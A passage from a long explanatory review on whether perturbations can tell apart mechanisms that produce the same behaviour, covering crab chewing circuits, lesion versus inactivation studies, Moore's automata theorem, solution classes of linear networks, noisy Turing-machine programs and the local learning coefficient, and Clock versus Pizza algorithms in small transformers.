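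So neither mechanism is more robust overall. Release circuits tolerate changes in the strength of their synapses and H current but can fail in the heat, and escape circuits show the opposite pattern, at least when the artificial currents do not vary with temperature. Reviewers for eLife, which published the study, objected that it did not define "robust" precisely. For example, a release circuit that slows by a quarter but keeps alternating is robust if the criterion is whether the rhythm survives, but sensitive if the criterion is its speed.

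### Two chewing circuits with one rhythm

Artificial synapses give the experimenter control, but they leave open whether natural circuits behave the same way. Powell, Marder and Nusbaum (2021) tested this with two natural versions of the crab's gastric mill rhythm, in which the teeth alternately protract and retract. The neuron LG fires during protraction, the neuron Int1 fires during retraction, and each inhibits the other. Experimenters can start the rhythm by stimulating MCN1, a neuron that signals to the ganglion from elsewhere in the nervous system, or by bathing the ganglion in the peptide CabPK. The two methods produce much the same pattern through different mechanisms.

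Rodriguez (2014), in *Distinct Circuit States Enable State-dependent Flexibility in a Rhythm Generating Network*, worked out how they differ. When MCN1 is active, it releases a peptide that switches on the neuromodulator-activated current in LG. The current builds up during retraction until LG fires a burst. LG then inhibits MCN1's endings, which stops the peptide release, and the burst ends as the current decays.

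CabPK activates the same current, but in the CabPK rhythm this current only provides steady background support, and a second current triggers the bursts. The second current recovers while Int1 inhibits LG, makes LG fire once it has recovered enough, and then inactivates. When Rodriguez used dynamic clamp to cancel either current during the CabPK rhythm, the rhythm stopped.

Powell and colleagues perturbed both rhythms with the hormone CCAP and with GPR, a sensory neuron that responds when certain stomach muscles stretch. The rhythms responded differently to CCAP but not to GPR. *Degenerate circuits use distinct mechanisms to respond similarly to the same perturbation*, an earlier version of the study, reports that CCAP prolonged protraction in the MCN1 rhythm but shortened retraction in the CabPK rhythm, which made the CabPK rhythm faster. It also reports that stimulating GPR during retraction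 prolonged retraction in both rhythms.

Rodriguez had seen the same pattern in earlier experiments. A high dose of CCAP cut the average cycle of the CabPK rhythm from 16.5 to 12.9 seconds in four preparations, almost entirely by shortening retraction. GPR stimulation lengthened retraction from 11.6 to 31.4 seconds in six preparations and left protraction at 4.4 seconds. An experimenter who tried only GPR would have had no reason to suspect two mechanisms, so a matching response to one perturbation does not show that two circuits work the same way.

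The responses would also have been a poor guide to the mechanisms. CCAP activates the same current in the same neuron in both rhythms, even though its effects on the two rhythms differ. GPR has the same effect on both rhythms, but not through the same synapse. In the MCN1 rhythm it works by reducing the release of peptide from MCN1, which it cannot do in the CabPK rhythm because that rhythm does not need MCN1.

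Rodriguez's best explanation for the CabPK rhythm was that GPR inhibits LG directly by releasing serotonin. Silencing another neuron that GPR excites did not remove the effect, and a puff of serotonin prolonged retraction in the first two trials, from 4.2 to 69.5 seconds and from 3.6 to 25.0 seconds. This is good evidence that serotonin can produce the effect, but two trials cannot show that the direct route accounts for all of it.

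A perturbation that fails to separate two circuits might succeed at another dose or another moment. In seven preparations, a low dose of CCAP had no consistent effect on the CabPK rhythm, although the MCN1 rhythm responds to doses about a hundred times lower. Timing may matter for the sensory neuron GPR. In Rodriguez's computer model of the CabPK circuit, activating GPR during protraction shortened LG's burst from 2.7 to about 1.5 seconds, whereas experimenters had found that stimulating it during protraction had no effect in the MCN1 rhythm. If the real CabPK circuit behaves like the model, stimulating GPR during protraction could distinguish the two circuits.

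Morozova and colleagues suggest that the MCN1 rhythm may use release and the CabPK rhythm escape. CCAP activates the current that slowed their release circuits, and it slows the MCN1 rhythm. The match is only partial, because that current did not change the speed of their escape circuits, but CCAP speeds up the CabPK rhythm. They also point out that a rise of just 3°C can stop the MCN1 rhythm, as one might expect from release, while a third version of the gastric mill rhythm works from 7 to 25°C. But Städele and Stein's warming experiments suggest that heat tolerance depends instead on how much neuromodulator the upstream neurons supply. The responses known so far fit both explanations.

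Even a real difference between groups may not be enough to classify a single circuit. In *Modulation by neuropeptides with overlapping targets* (2024), researchers applied three neuropeptides to the pyloric circuit. On average, the rhythm under one peptide differed measurably from the rhythms under the other two, one of which was CCAP. But individual preparations overlapped too much for anyone to reliably identify the peptide from a single rhythm.

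### Working backwards from stability

Several perturbations together should narrow down the possibilities further than one. Finding out how far is hard in living tissue, where nobody can measure every current, but a simulation gives access to all of them. Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020), in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, simulated pairs of neurons that inhibit each other, like those of Morozova and colleagues. They made 750 model neurons, each with random strengths for seven types of ion channel, the pores that carry a neuron's currents. About half of the 281,625 possible pairs could produce a suitable rhythm with the right synapses, and the researchers analyzed 7,690 of the resulting circuits.

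In every circuit, the second neuron began its burst halfway through the cycle, to within 3% of a cycle. Cycle length varied more, from 100 to 800 milliseconds. Onasch and Gjorgjieva then strengthened or weakened one type of channel in one neuron over 15 steps, and measured at each step how far the timing had moved from its starting value. The circuit's stability under that perturbation, θ, is how close the timing stayed to its starting value, averaged over all the steps.

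Some perturbations had similar effects on many circuits, and a clustering method grouped these together. The groups are useful for choosing tests, because running a second perturbation adds little if it nearly always gives the same result as the first.

Onasch and Gjorgjieva could also predict the effect of changing two conductances at once from the effects of changing each alone. They fitted the formula

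θ₁₂ = (αθ₁ + βθ₂)^γ,

where α, β and γ are constants. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the two separate stabilities are 0.8 and 0.4. The combined stability is 0.6 if γ is 1, but it drops to 0.36 if γ is 2. Predictions of this kind matter because injuries and neuromodulators often change several conductances together.

To connect stability with the circuit's parts, Onasch and Gjorgjieva took the most stable and least stable fifths of the circuits for each perturbation. They trained a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart from the strengths, or conductances, of the channels and synapses. This simple classifier multiplies each conductance by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the sum is above a cutoff. The weights show which combinations of conductances make a circuit stable. Conversely, a circuit that resists a perturbation probably has one of these combinations. Onasch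 and Gjorgjieva report that some combinations predict the response even if all the other conductances are unknown.

However, the test reveals only the combination. Suppose a circuit is stable whenever the strengths of two channels add up to more than 1. A stable circuit might then have strengths of 0.9 and 0.2, or 0.2 and 0.9, and the test cannot tell these apart. One also learns nothing about any conductance with a weight near zero. A different perturbation would add a different constraint, but any conductance that affects none of the tests would stay unknown. The classifier's task was also fairly easy, because its training excluded the middle three-fifths of the circuits. Finally, a real circuit might not belong to the family of models that the weights came from.

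The type of perturbation limits what one can recover, too. In more recent simulations, researchers built 100 models of the pyloric circuit with similar rhythms and widely different conductances. Each model has 27 intrinsic conductances, which belong to the neurons themselves, and 7 synaptic ones. The researchers changed all the conductances of one type at once, replacing each value g with

g(1 + δu),

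where u is a random number between −1 and 1, chosen separately for each conductance. With δ = 0.2, for instance, no conductance changes by more than 20%. For each model they drew 1,000 sets of random changes at each value of δ, and a trained classifier decided how many of the altered circuits still had a pyloric rhythm.

The rhythm was more sensitive to changes in the neurons than to changes in the synapses. Each model gave two curves, one for each type of conductance, showing how the share of normal rhythms declined as δ grew. These curves had nearly the same shape in every model. A single dimension accounted for 97.6% of the variation among them, so each curve can be described by roughly one number, which measures how easily the rhythm breaks. Each model therefore has only two such numbers, which cannot determine its 34 conductances.

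The researchers also changed two conductances at a time in two of the models and mapped the combinations that preserved the rhythm. The maps had different shapes. One of the models was close to failure in one neuron but could tolerate larger changes in the others. Random changes to everything at once average over these details, so they measure overall fragility well but reveal little about how a particular circuit works.

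### When silencing one area disrupts another

All these inferences assume that a perturbation acts only where the experimenter applies it. In a larger nervous system, silencing one area can also disturb the areas that receive its signals. The neuroscientist Bence Ölveczky's lab found this problem by accident, according to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*. The researchers had trained rats to press a lever in a certain pattern. When they injected a drug that temporarily silenced part of the motor cortex, the rats could no longer produce the pattern, which would normally count as evidence that the skill depends on that area. But an injection accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex, and Ölveczky decided to destroy the area to see whether the effect would be the same.

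*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) reports that temporarily silencing a brain area severely degraded learned movements, yet the skill came back on its own after the area was permanently destroyed. The same was true in songbirds, where temporarily silencing an area called Nif disrupted courtship song, but birds that had permanently lost Nif recovered their song.

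In the songbirds, Otchy and colleagues also traced the cause. Nif sends signals to HVC, another area that controls song, and silencing Nif immediately disturbed HVC's activity. After permanent damage to Nif, this disturbance faded within days, as the song recovered. HVC apparently adjusts to losing its usual input and can then support the song without it. The temporary silencing therefore showed that HVC is vulnerable to a sudden loss of input, not that Nif contains part of the song. They did not trace the cause in the rats, so the explanation there is an inference from the similar pattern.

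The timing of a test matters for the same reason. *What can we learn from inactivation studies* (2022), a review of work on the auditory cortex, notes that performance often keeps changing long after an inactivation and that the worst impairments tend to come early. Sakurai and colleagues also measured an early effect in their sea slugs, but the injury is not their only evidence for a specific synapse.

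Recovery does not prove that the lost brain area had no role, either, because another area may have taken over. *Methods matter* (2018), a guide to permanent and temporary lesions, gives an example from the control of rapid eye movements in animals. Permanently destroying either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus impairs these movements only for a while, but destroying both causes a lasting impairment. Each area can evidently make up for the loss of the other.

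An animal can also recover its behavior without recovering its original internal activity. For *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* (2023), researchers permanently muted many inhibitory neurons in HVC. The birds' songs were badly degraded for 30 to 90 days, then became highly similar to the originals. But single neurons in HVC still fired less than normal when the birds were in the dark and not singing, and one type of slow electrical rhythm remained unusually strong.

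## Mathematical results on what perturbations can and cannot reveal

For some simple machines and networks, mathematicians can describe all the mechanisms that give the same outputs and work out exactly which tests would tell them apart. Nobody can list all the circuits that might produce an animal's behavior.

### What outputs leave open

The oldest result of this kind concerns finite-state machines. Such a machine has a finite number of states. Each input symbol moves it to a new state according to a fixed table, and each state produces an output symbol. In 1956, Edward F. Moore asked what someone could learn about an unknown machine by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) recounts Moore's proof that no finite series of such observations can identify the machine. For any experiment, there are other machines that would have given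 the same results but would behave differently in some further experiment.

The proof is that any table that fits the record could be the whole table of a small machine or part of the table of a larger one. If a machine has output 0 a thousand times in a row, it may output 0 forever, or it may contain a counter that makes it output 1 on the next step. Observations can therefore establish a minimum number of states for a machine, but never a maximum. Fields points out that people can still propose a model of the machine and test it, but no amount of testing can show that the model is complete.

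The result depends on not knowing how large the machine is. Suppose two machines have at most n states each, and the experimenter can restart both from fixed initial states. If their outputs ever differ, they differ on some input sequence of at most 2n − 2 symbols. With ten states each and two input symbols, trying all 262,144 sequences of 18 symbols would show whether they behave identically. With 100 states each, there would be about 4 × 10⁵⁹ sequences to try. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with*, no algorithm can identify every machine of a closely related type when the number of states is unknown, although a large share of them can still be identified.

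Moore also found that running one test can prevent another. *Empirical logic of finite automata* describes machines in which the input needed to check one statement about the initial state changes that state, so a second statement can no longer be checked. This is a real problem with animals but much less of one with artificial networks, because an experimenter can copy a network's weights and start every test from the same point.

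Even a complete list of a machine's outputs would not show how it works. In *Deterministic Automata*, Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996) describe two ten-state machines that can reproduce each other's outputs on every input, although neither can reproduce the other's internal transitions. They also prove that merging the states that no future input could tell apart reduces all machines with the same behavior to the same smallest machine, apart from the names of its states. Equivalent machines can differ only in how they use these interchangeable states, and the outputs never show which of them a machine is in.

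Perturbing the internal parts of two machines can distinguish them even when no input can, but only if the perturbation hits the right part. Suppose machine E has two states and reports whether it has received an even or an odd number of 1s. Machine F counts the 1s from 0 to 3, starts again at 0, and reports whether the count is even or odd. E and F agree on every input. If an experimenter damages the transition that returns each machine to its starting state, so that the machine stays where it is, E gives its first wrong answer at the second 1 and F at the fourth. But if the experimenter instead damages F's transition from 1 to 2 in the same way, F also fails at the second 1, and the two damaged machines agree on every input.

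### The many weights that solve one task

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe work out the corresponding problem for a simple neural network. It has two layers of weights and no activation function, so its output is

ŷ = W₂W₁x.

The matrix W₁ turns the input x into the activity of the hidden layer, h = W₁x, and W₂ turns that activity into the output. The output depends only on the product W₂W₁, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. Take any invertible matrix Q, which is a matrix whose effect another matrix, Q⁻¹, can undo. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ gives

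(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁.

The hidden activity changes from h to Qh, but the output stays the same on every input. Suppose a network has to copy two numbers, x₁ and x₂, to its output. One solution stores x₁ in the first hidden neuron and x₂ in the second. Another stores x₁ + x₂ in the first and x₂ in the second, and its second layer subtracts x₂ from the sum to recover x₁.

Changes of this kind cover all the solutions only if the input and output have the same number of dimensions and the task uses all of them. Otherwise the weights can vary in even more ways, because some combinations of inputs may never occur in training, others may occur but be irrelevant to the answer, and the hidden layer may have more dimensions than the task needs. Braun and colleagues chose weights that solve a task of placing items in a hierarchy, but that also make the hidden activity for those items, plotted as points,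 form the shape of an elephant. They did this to show how little the task constrains the hidden layer.

Neuroscientists often summarize hidden activity by how similar it is for each pair of inputs. If the columns of a matrix X are the training inputs and H = W₁X is the resulting hidden activity, these similarities are the entries of HᵀH. Rotating the hidden activity leaves them unchanged, but stretching it does not. Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific if the training data fully determine the similarities, and task-agnostic if the similarities also depend on the network's particular weights.

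They divide the solutions into four classes by what the weights minimize besides the training error. Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

| Class of solution | Also minimizes | Representation |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing else | task-agnostic |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | task-agnostic |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | task-specific |
| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | task-specific |

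The classes differ in how they treat an input that is always zero in the training data. In a general linear solution, this input can have any effect on the output, because the training data don't constrain it. In a least-squares solution, it has no effect on the output, though it may still change hidden activity if the second layer cancels the change. In a minimum weight-norm solution, its weights are zero. In a minimum representation-norm solution, its weights can take any value, since they never affect hidden activity during training.

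### Which kinds of noise can tell solutions apart

One might expect that a network has to represent a task in a sensible way if it generalizes well to new data or withstands noise in its inputs. For these linear networks, neither is true. The error on a second set of data depends only on the product W₂W₁. So does the effect of input noise. If every input receives independent noise with variance σ², the expected loss rises by

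(σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖².

The least-squares solutions keep this as small as possible, but their hidden activity can be almost anything. This is because any two networks that compute the same function, linear or nonlinear, produce the same outputs under any change to their inputs, including random noise, unusual images and carefully chosen attacks.

Noise in the weights is different because it acts between the layers. The hidden activity multiplies any error in W₂, and the weights in W₂ multiply any error in W₁. With the noise in each layer suitably scaled, the expected loss is a constant plus a term proportional to

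‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖².

Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimize this, so a network that is maximally robust to this kind of noise must have a task-specific representation. The theorem covers only the most robust networks, so a network that tolerates weight noise fairly well might still have an unusual representation.

Braun and colleagues checked whether the same pattern holds in nonlinear networks. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognize handwritten digits, starting from eight sets of random weights. They then altered each network in four ways that left its output on the data unchanged, and compared the altered network's error under noise with the original's.

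| Alteration | Under input noise | Under weight noise |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale neurons | no worse | worse |
| Add neurons with no outgoing weight | no worse | worse |
| Duplicate neurons and halve their outgoing weights | no worse | worse, but less so |
| Change how the network treats pixel patterns absent from the data | worse | no worse |

The first three alterations preserve the output on every possible input, so input noise could not have revealed them. The last preserves it only on the data, so input noise can reveal it by creating images outside the data. An experimenter who used only one type of noise would have missed at least one alteration. Two of the alterations, rescaling and adding neurons that do nothing until the noise gives them an outgoing weight, also seem too trivial to count as different mechanisms.

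Comparing hidden activity directly, instead of perturbing the weights, has its own problems. In simulations, Braun and colleagues moved networks at random among the solutions of a task and measured how well one network's hidden activity predicted another's. Prediction accuracy depended mainly on the class of solution rather than on whether the two networks computed the same function. For task-agnostic solutions, the correlation between two networks' patterns of similarity also fluctuated unpredictably as the weights changed, even when the function stayed the same.

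### Two weights with a product of six

The smallest possible version of this network has a single input, one hidden neuron and one output:

y = w₂w₁x.

Suppose the task is to multiply by six, so that w₁w₂ = 6. The pairs (w₁, w₂) = (1, 6) and (2, 3) both solve it. If noise changes the input by ξ, the output changes by 6ξ in both networks, so we cannot tell them apart by adding noise to the input.

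Now add independent noise ε₁ and ε₂ to the weights, each with mean zero and variance s². The output is

(w₂ + ε₂)(w₁ + ε₁)x = 6x + (w₂ε₁ + w₁ε₂)x + ε₁ε₂x.

For small noise, the last term is negligible. At x = 1, the variance of the output is then

(w₁² + w₂²)s²,

which is 37s² for (1, 6) and 13s² for (2, 3). With s = 0.1, the output typically strays from 6 by about 0.61 in one network and 0.36 in the other. An experimenter who knew that a network had one of these two pairs of weights could soon find out which. If the noise follows a normal distribution, odds of 20 to 1 take about 8 random draws on average when the true pair is (1, 6), and about 15 when it is (2, 3).

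The same test cannot distinguish (2, 3) from (3, 2), because both have a variance of 13s². Adding noise to only one weight does distinguish them. With noise in w₁ alone, the variance is w₂²s², which is 9s² for (2, 3) and 4s² for (3, 2). Disturbing everything at once adds together effects that could be distinguished one at a time. Similarly, randomly changing all the conductances in the simulated crab circuits measured only their overall fragility.

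However, these networks differ only by the rescaling described at the start, so the variances of 37s² and 13s² are a real difference in robustness but no evidence of a different algorithm. Changing how the noise is scaled even removes the difference. If the standard deviation of the noise is a fixed fraction c of each weight, the variance is

w₂²(cw₁)² + w₁²(cw₂)² = 2c²(w₁w₂)² = 72c²

for every pair. Noise of this kind ignores rescaling, which makes it a better choice for someone who is looking for differences in algorithm. It would also miss a fragility that matters if the actual errors in a device are the same size for every weight.

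A spare copy of the hidden neuron does not necessarily help either. Suppose the network has two copies of the neuron, each with incoming weight w₁ and outgoing weight w₂/2. With independent noise of variance s² in all four weights, the variance of the output is

(2w₁² + w₂²/2)s².

For (2, 3), duplication lowers the variance slightly, from 13s² to 12.5s². For (3, 2), duplication raises the variance to 20s², because the large hidden activity now passes through two noisy outgoing weights instead of one. A redundant network can therefore be more sensitive to noise than the original, although losing a neuron would affect it less.

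### Programs with faulty instructions

A neural network's weights are continuous, so they can be perturbed by small amounts, but a computer program consists of discrete symbols, and changing one is never a small change. Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, make small perturbations of programs possible by letting each symbol be wrong with some probability.

The programs are Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on a tape. A machine's code is a table that gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move for each combination of a symbol and an internal state. A second machine, the simulator, runs the program by looking up entries in this table. In a noisy code, every entry is a probability distribution over the possible values, and the simulator draws a new sample each time it needs the entry. Ordinary programs are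 the special case in which every distribution puts all its probability on one value. A continuous space of slightly faulty versions therefore surrounds each ordinary program.

The main example is a program that accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. It uses three symbols (A, B and blank) and two states ("reject" and "accept"), so its table has six rows. Each row has five possible errors (two wrong symbols, one wrong state and two wrong directions), so the table has 30.

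An error syndrome records which readings go wrong during a run, and how. The influence function g_i(x) counts the syndromes with a single error, of type i, that change the answer on input x. It also gives how fast the probability of a wrong answer starts to rise when errors of type i become possible. Murfet and Troiani worked out all 30 influence functions for six short strings and a run of two steps. For 24 of the error types, a single misreading never changes the answer on these strings. The table shows the other six.

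| Error in the program | A | B | AB | BA | AA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank while rejecting: accept | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A while rejecting: keep rejecting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A while accepting: reject | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B while rejecting: accept | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B while rejecting: stay in place | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B while rejecting: move left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

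Three of these errors affect only the string BA, so someone who saw the program fail only on BA could not tell which of the three had occurred, even with the complete table. The same problem arises in the crab experiments, where different faults might produce the same crash.

Murfet and Troiani combine the influence functions into a description of the space around the program. They measure how bad a noisy code w is by the average squared probability of a wrong answer,

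H(w) = E_x[P(wrong answer on x)²],

where E_x is the average over inputs. H is zero for a correct program. How it curves upward around the program depends on its second derivatives, which form a matrix called the Hessian:

∂²H/∂w_i∂w_j = 2 E_x[g_i(x) g_j(x)].

Two errors have a large entry in this matrix if they tend to change the answer on the same inputs. For example, if the six strings are equally likely, the entry for "A while rejecting: keep rejecting" and "B while rejecting: stay in place" is 2 × (1 × 2)/6 = 2/3, because both affect BA. The entry for "A while rejecting: keep rejecting" and "A while accepting: reject" is zero, because they never affect the same string.

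The 30 errors produce four independent patterns, so H curves upward in only four of the 30 directions. Murfet and Troiani call the flat directions degenerate, a mathematical term distinct from degeneracy in biology. These directions are flat only up to second order, and combinations of errors can still change the answer. For example, one pair of errors changes the answer on the string A, although neither error does so alone.

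The Hessian can also reflect how a program is organized. Suppose a program sorts its inputs into two groups and handles each group with separate instructions. An error in one group's instructions never affects the other group, so the Hessian entries that pair instructions from different groups are all zero, which gives the matrix a block structure. This test is more informative than measuring a program's overall fragility because it compares which inputs each error affects. But the zeros do not prove that a program has separate branches, since they also appear when two errors happen not to affect any of the same test inputs.

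### The local learning coefficient

A program that corrects its own errors is flatter than one that does not. Suppose a program depends on a single entry that is wrong with probability w. If the simulator reads the entry once, the probability of a wrong answer is w and H = w². If the program reads it three times and takes a majority vote, a wrong answer requires at least two wrong readings, which has probability

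3w²(1 − w) + w³ = 3w² − 2w³.

For small w, H is then about 9w⁴. At w = 0.01, the program that reads once gives a wrong answer in 1% of runs, and the one that votes does so in about 0.03%. Without errors, both programs always give the right answer, so they compute the same function. Their local geometry differs because it depends on what happens when a part fails, and the two programs use the part differently.

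The local learning coefficient, written λ, measures this kind of flatness with a single number. Let K(w) measure how far the predictions of w are from the true ones, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Near a correct program, K is proportional to H up to constant factors. The exact definition uses the integral

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)ᶻ φ(w) dw

over a small region around the program, where φ is a smooth, positive weighting called the prior. After mathematicians extend ζ to negative values of z, it becomes infinite at certain points, and λ is the distance from zero to the nearest of them. With K = w² and a constant prior on the interval from 0 to 1, the integral is 1/(2z + 1), which becomes infinite at z = −1/2, so λ = 1/2. With K = w⁴ it is 1/(4z + 1), so λ = 1/4.

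Roughly, λ describes how quickly the set of nearly correct codes shrinks as the tolerance t gets smaller. For small t, the share of codes with K below t is proportional to t^λ, apart from slower-changing factors. If t becomes 10,000 times smaller, the set shrinks 100-fold when λ = 1/2 but only 10-fold when λ = 1/4.

In Bayesian inference from n examples, the probability assigned to the neighborhood of a correct program is roughly proportional to n^(−λ). With 10,000 examples, and again leaving out slower factors, the voting program's neighborhood would get about ten times as much probability as that of the program that reads once, even though the two programs give identical answers. Murfet and Troiani conclude that Bayesian inference can favor one algorithm over another that makes the same predictions.

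They also prove a general bound. If a program corrects any combination of up to C errors chosen from d allowed types, then

λ ≤ d/(2(C + 1)).

The majority vote has d = 1 and C = 1, so its bound is 1/4, which it reaches. The program that looks for an A corrects any single error from the 24 harmless types. If only those can occur, its coefficient is at most 24/4 = 6, whereas the bound without error correction would be 12. The restriction to certain errors is necessary because, if every entry can be wrong, an error in the last step can change the final state, with no later step to correct it. The bound therefore does not show that adding error correction to a program always lowers its coefficient in the full space of errors.

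The coefficient treats the two-weight networks differently from weight noise. With a squared-error loss of ½(w₁w₂ − 6)² at x = 1, the Hessian is

| | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | w₂² | w₁w₂ |
| w₂ | w₁w₂ | w₁² |

Its diagonal adds up to 37 for (1, 6) and 13 for (2, 3), the same numbers as in the noise test. But λ is 1/2 for both pairs, because in each case the loss is curved in one direction and flat along the curve w₁w₂ = 6. Any two solutions of the linear network related by an invertible matrix Q also have the same λ, since Q maps the surroundings of one solution onto those of the other without changing the loss. A difference in λ therefore cannot come from rescaling alone. However, λ also does not reflect the differences in hidden activity and noise tolerance that Q creates, and two unrelated programs may have the same λ by chance.

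### How much depends on the encoding

A program's local geometry depends on how the simulator reads the code, because that determines which errors can occur and where they have an effect. Murfet and Troiani illustrate this with a simulator that recognizes part of a program and looks up the answer in a built-in table instead of running the instructions. Any structure in the skipped part would then not affect the geometry. They expect different simulators to give different geometries, and they know of no theory of which features would stay the same.

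Their model of noise has other unusual features. The simulator draws independent samples every time a later step depends on an uncertain entry, even if the same run has already used that entry. It also runs for a number of steps fixed in advance, which matters because an error can send a program that normally stops into an endless loop. There are many other ways to make programs continuous, but Murfet and Troiani argue that most would have no precise connection between the geometry and the program's steps.

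Even with one encoding, a single perturbation may fail to separate two programs. Murfet and Troiani compared the program that looks for an A with a second one found by computer search. The first program stays where it is after it finds an A, while the second erases what it reads and moves left. They tested the same error in both programs, a failure to switch from rejecting to accepting when the program reads an A. In both, this error changed the answer only on BA. If it is the only possible error, the two Hessians are identical and λ is 1/2 for each. They worked out the effects of all 30 errors only for the first program, so their example does not show which other error would separate the two.

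### From small examples to large networks

A neural network already has continuous weights, so it needs no special encoding. But a small change in a weight does not correspond to misreading an instruction, and the formula that links the Hessian to counts of error syndromes does not apply. Murfet and Troiani only hypothesize that the geometry around a trained network reflects its internal structure in a similar way. They see their result as theoretical support for efforts to infer a network's structure from this geometry, but it does not show how to translate a flat direction into a mechanism.

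The comparison of programs also assumes that each program fits the data perfectly and that there are very many examples. With fewer examples, Bayesian inference may favor a flatter program that is slightly wrong. Unlike Bayesian inference, training a network follows one path through the weights from a particular starting point, and it need not end where the Bayesian probability is highest.

Braun and colleagues could describe every solution for the linear networks, but they note that this is not yet possible for nonlinear networks in general, even those with two layers. Their experiments with digits therefore show only what certain known alterations do, and a network trained in another way might differ from the original in ways those alterations don't cover.

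The calculations also grow quickly with model size. The program that looks for an A has 30 possible errors, so its Hessian is a table of 900 numbers, small enough to work out by hand. A network with 784 input pixels, 1,024 hidden neurons and ten outputs has about 813,000 weights, so its Hessian has about 660 billion numbers.

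## Small networks compared on every possible input

A network that adds two numbers on a clock face with 59 hours has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so a researcher can test all of them. If two such networks give the right answer on every input, they can differ only in how they reach it.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task, which is called modular addition. The network converts each number into a list of values called an embedding, then scores every possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score. In many of the networks, the embeddings arrange the 59 numbers around several circles. On each circle, the number t sits at the angle wt, where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number that differs between circles.

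One way to use such a circle is to add the two angles. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Together they make 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found this algorithm, now known as the Clock, in a similar transformer. It requires multiplication, because the network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

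The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies inside the circle in the direction of 15°, and doubling that angle gives 30°. The numbers 6 and 7 also add up to 1, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 195°. Doubling gives 390°, which is 30° again. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the center, so the network only has to work out which line a midpoint is on. For the doubling, it can use the approximation

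|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

Absolute values are easy for ReLU neurons, since |z| = σ(z) + σ(−z).

The two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest at the right answer. The extra factor in the Pizza is the distance of the midpoint from the center, so its scores are lower for numbers that are far apart on the circle. On the 12-hour clock, with k = 1, the right answers receive these scores:

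| Sum | Right answer | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 + 8 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the numbers are opposite each other, so both midpoints fall on the center and the Pizza cannot distinguish 8 from 10. With 59 hours, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but numbers 29 apart are nearly so, and their extra factor is only 0.03 on the circle with k = 1. On the circle with k = 2 it is almost 1, so a network that uses several circles can still get every sum right.

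### Measures that separate the two

Zhong and colleagues focused on two trained networks. In Model A the attention was constant, so the network simply added the two embeddings together. Model B had normal attention, which can multiply. To compare them, Zhong and colleagues calculated how the score for an answer would respond to a tiny change in each of the two embeddings. The result for each embedding is a gradient, an arrow that points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. *Gradient symmetricity* is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, averaged over a sample of inputs and answers:

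s = average of sim(∂Q/∂E_a, ∂Q/∂E_b),

where Q is the score, E_a and E_b are the embeddings, and sim is the cosine.

In the Pizza, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so a small change to either one has the same effect and s is 1. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. For an exact Clock with one circle, the cosine is cos(w(a − b)), which averages zero over all pairs. Model A's score of 0.99 fits the Pizza almost perfectly, while Model B's score of 0.33 lies between the two ideals.

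The slightly changed embeddings do not correspond to any of the 59 numbers. The test can separate the models because it runs them on inputs just outside the set on which they agree.

A second measure, *distance irrelevance*, needs no perturbation. It is the typical spread in the right answer's score among pairs with the same a − b, divided by the spread among all pairs. The Pizza should give a low value because its scores depend on a − b. The measured values were 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B. The two models are therefore behaviorally equivalent only if the output is taken to be the chosen answer, since anyone who can see the scores can tell them apart without perturbing them.

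Zhong and colleagues also tested the models with only one circle left in the embeddings. Model A's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong at certain values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b. When they kept the six main dimensions of the embeddings, enough for three circles, Model A got 91.4% of the sums right and Model B got all of them right.

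With one circle left, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in Model A's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. If nobody had thought of the Pizza formula, 75% might have seemed like reasonable support for the Clock.

Even the Pizza account is incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling step by listing that layer's outputs for every input, but did not explain how the layer produces them.

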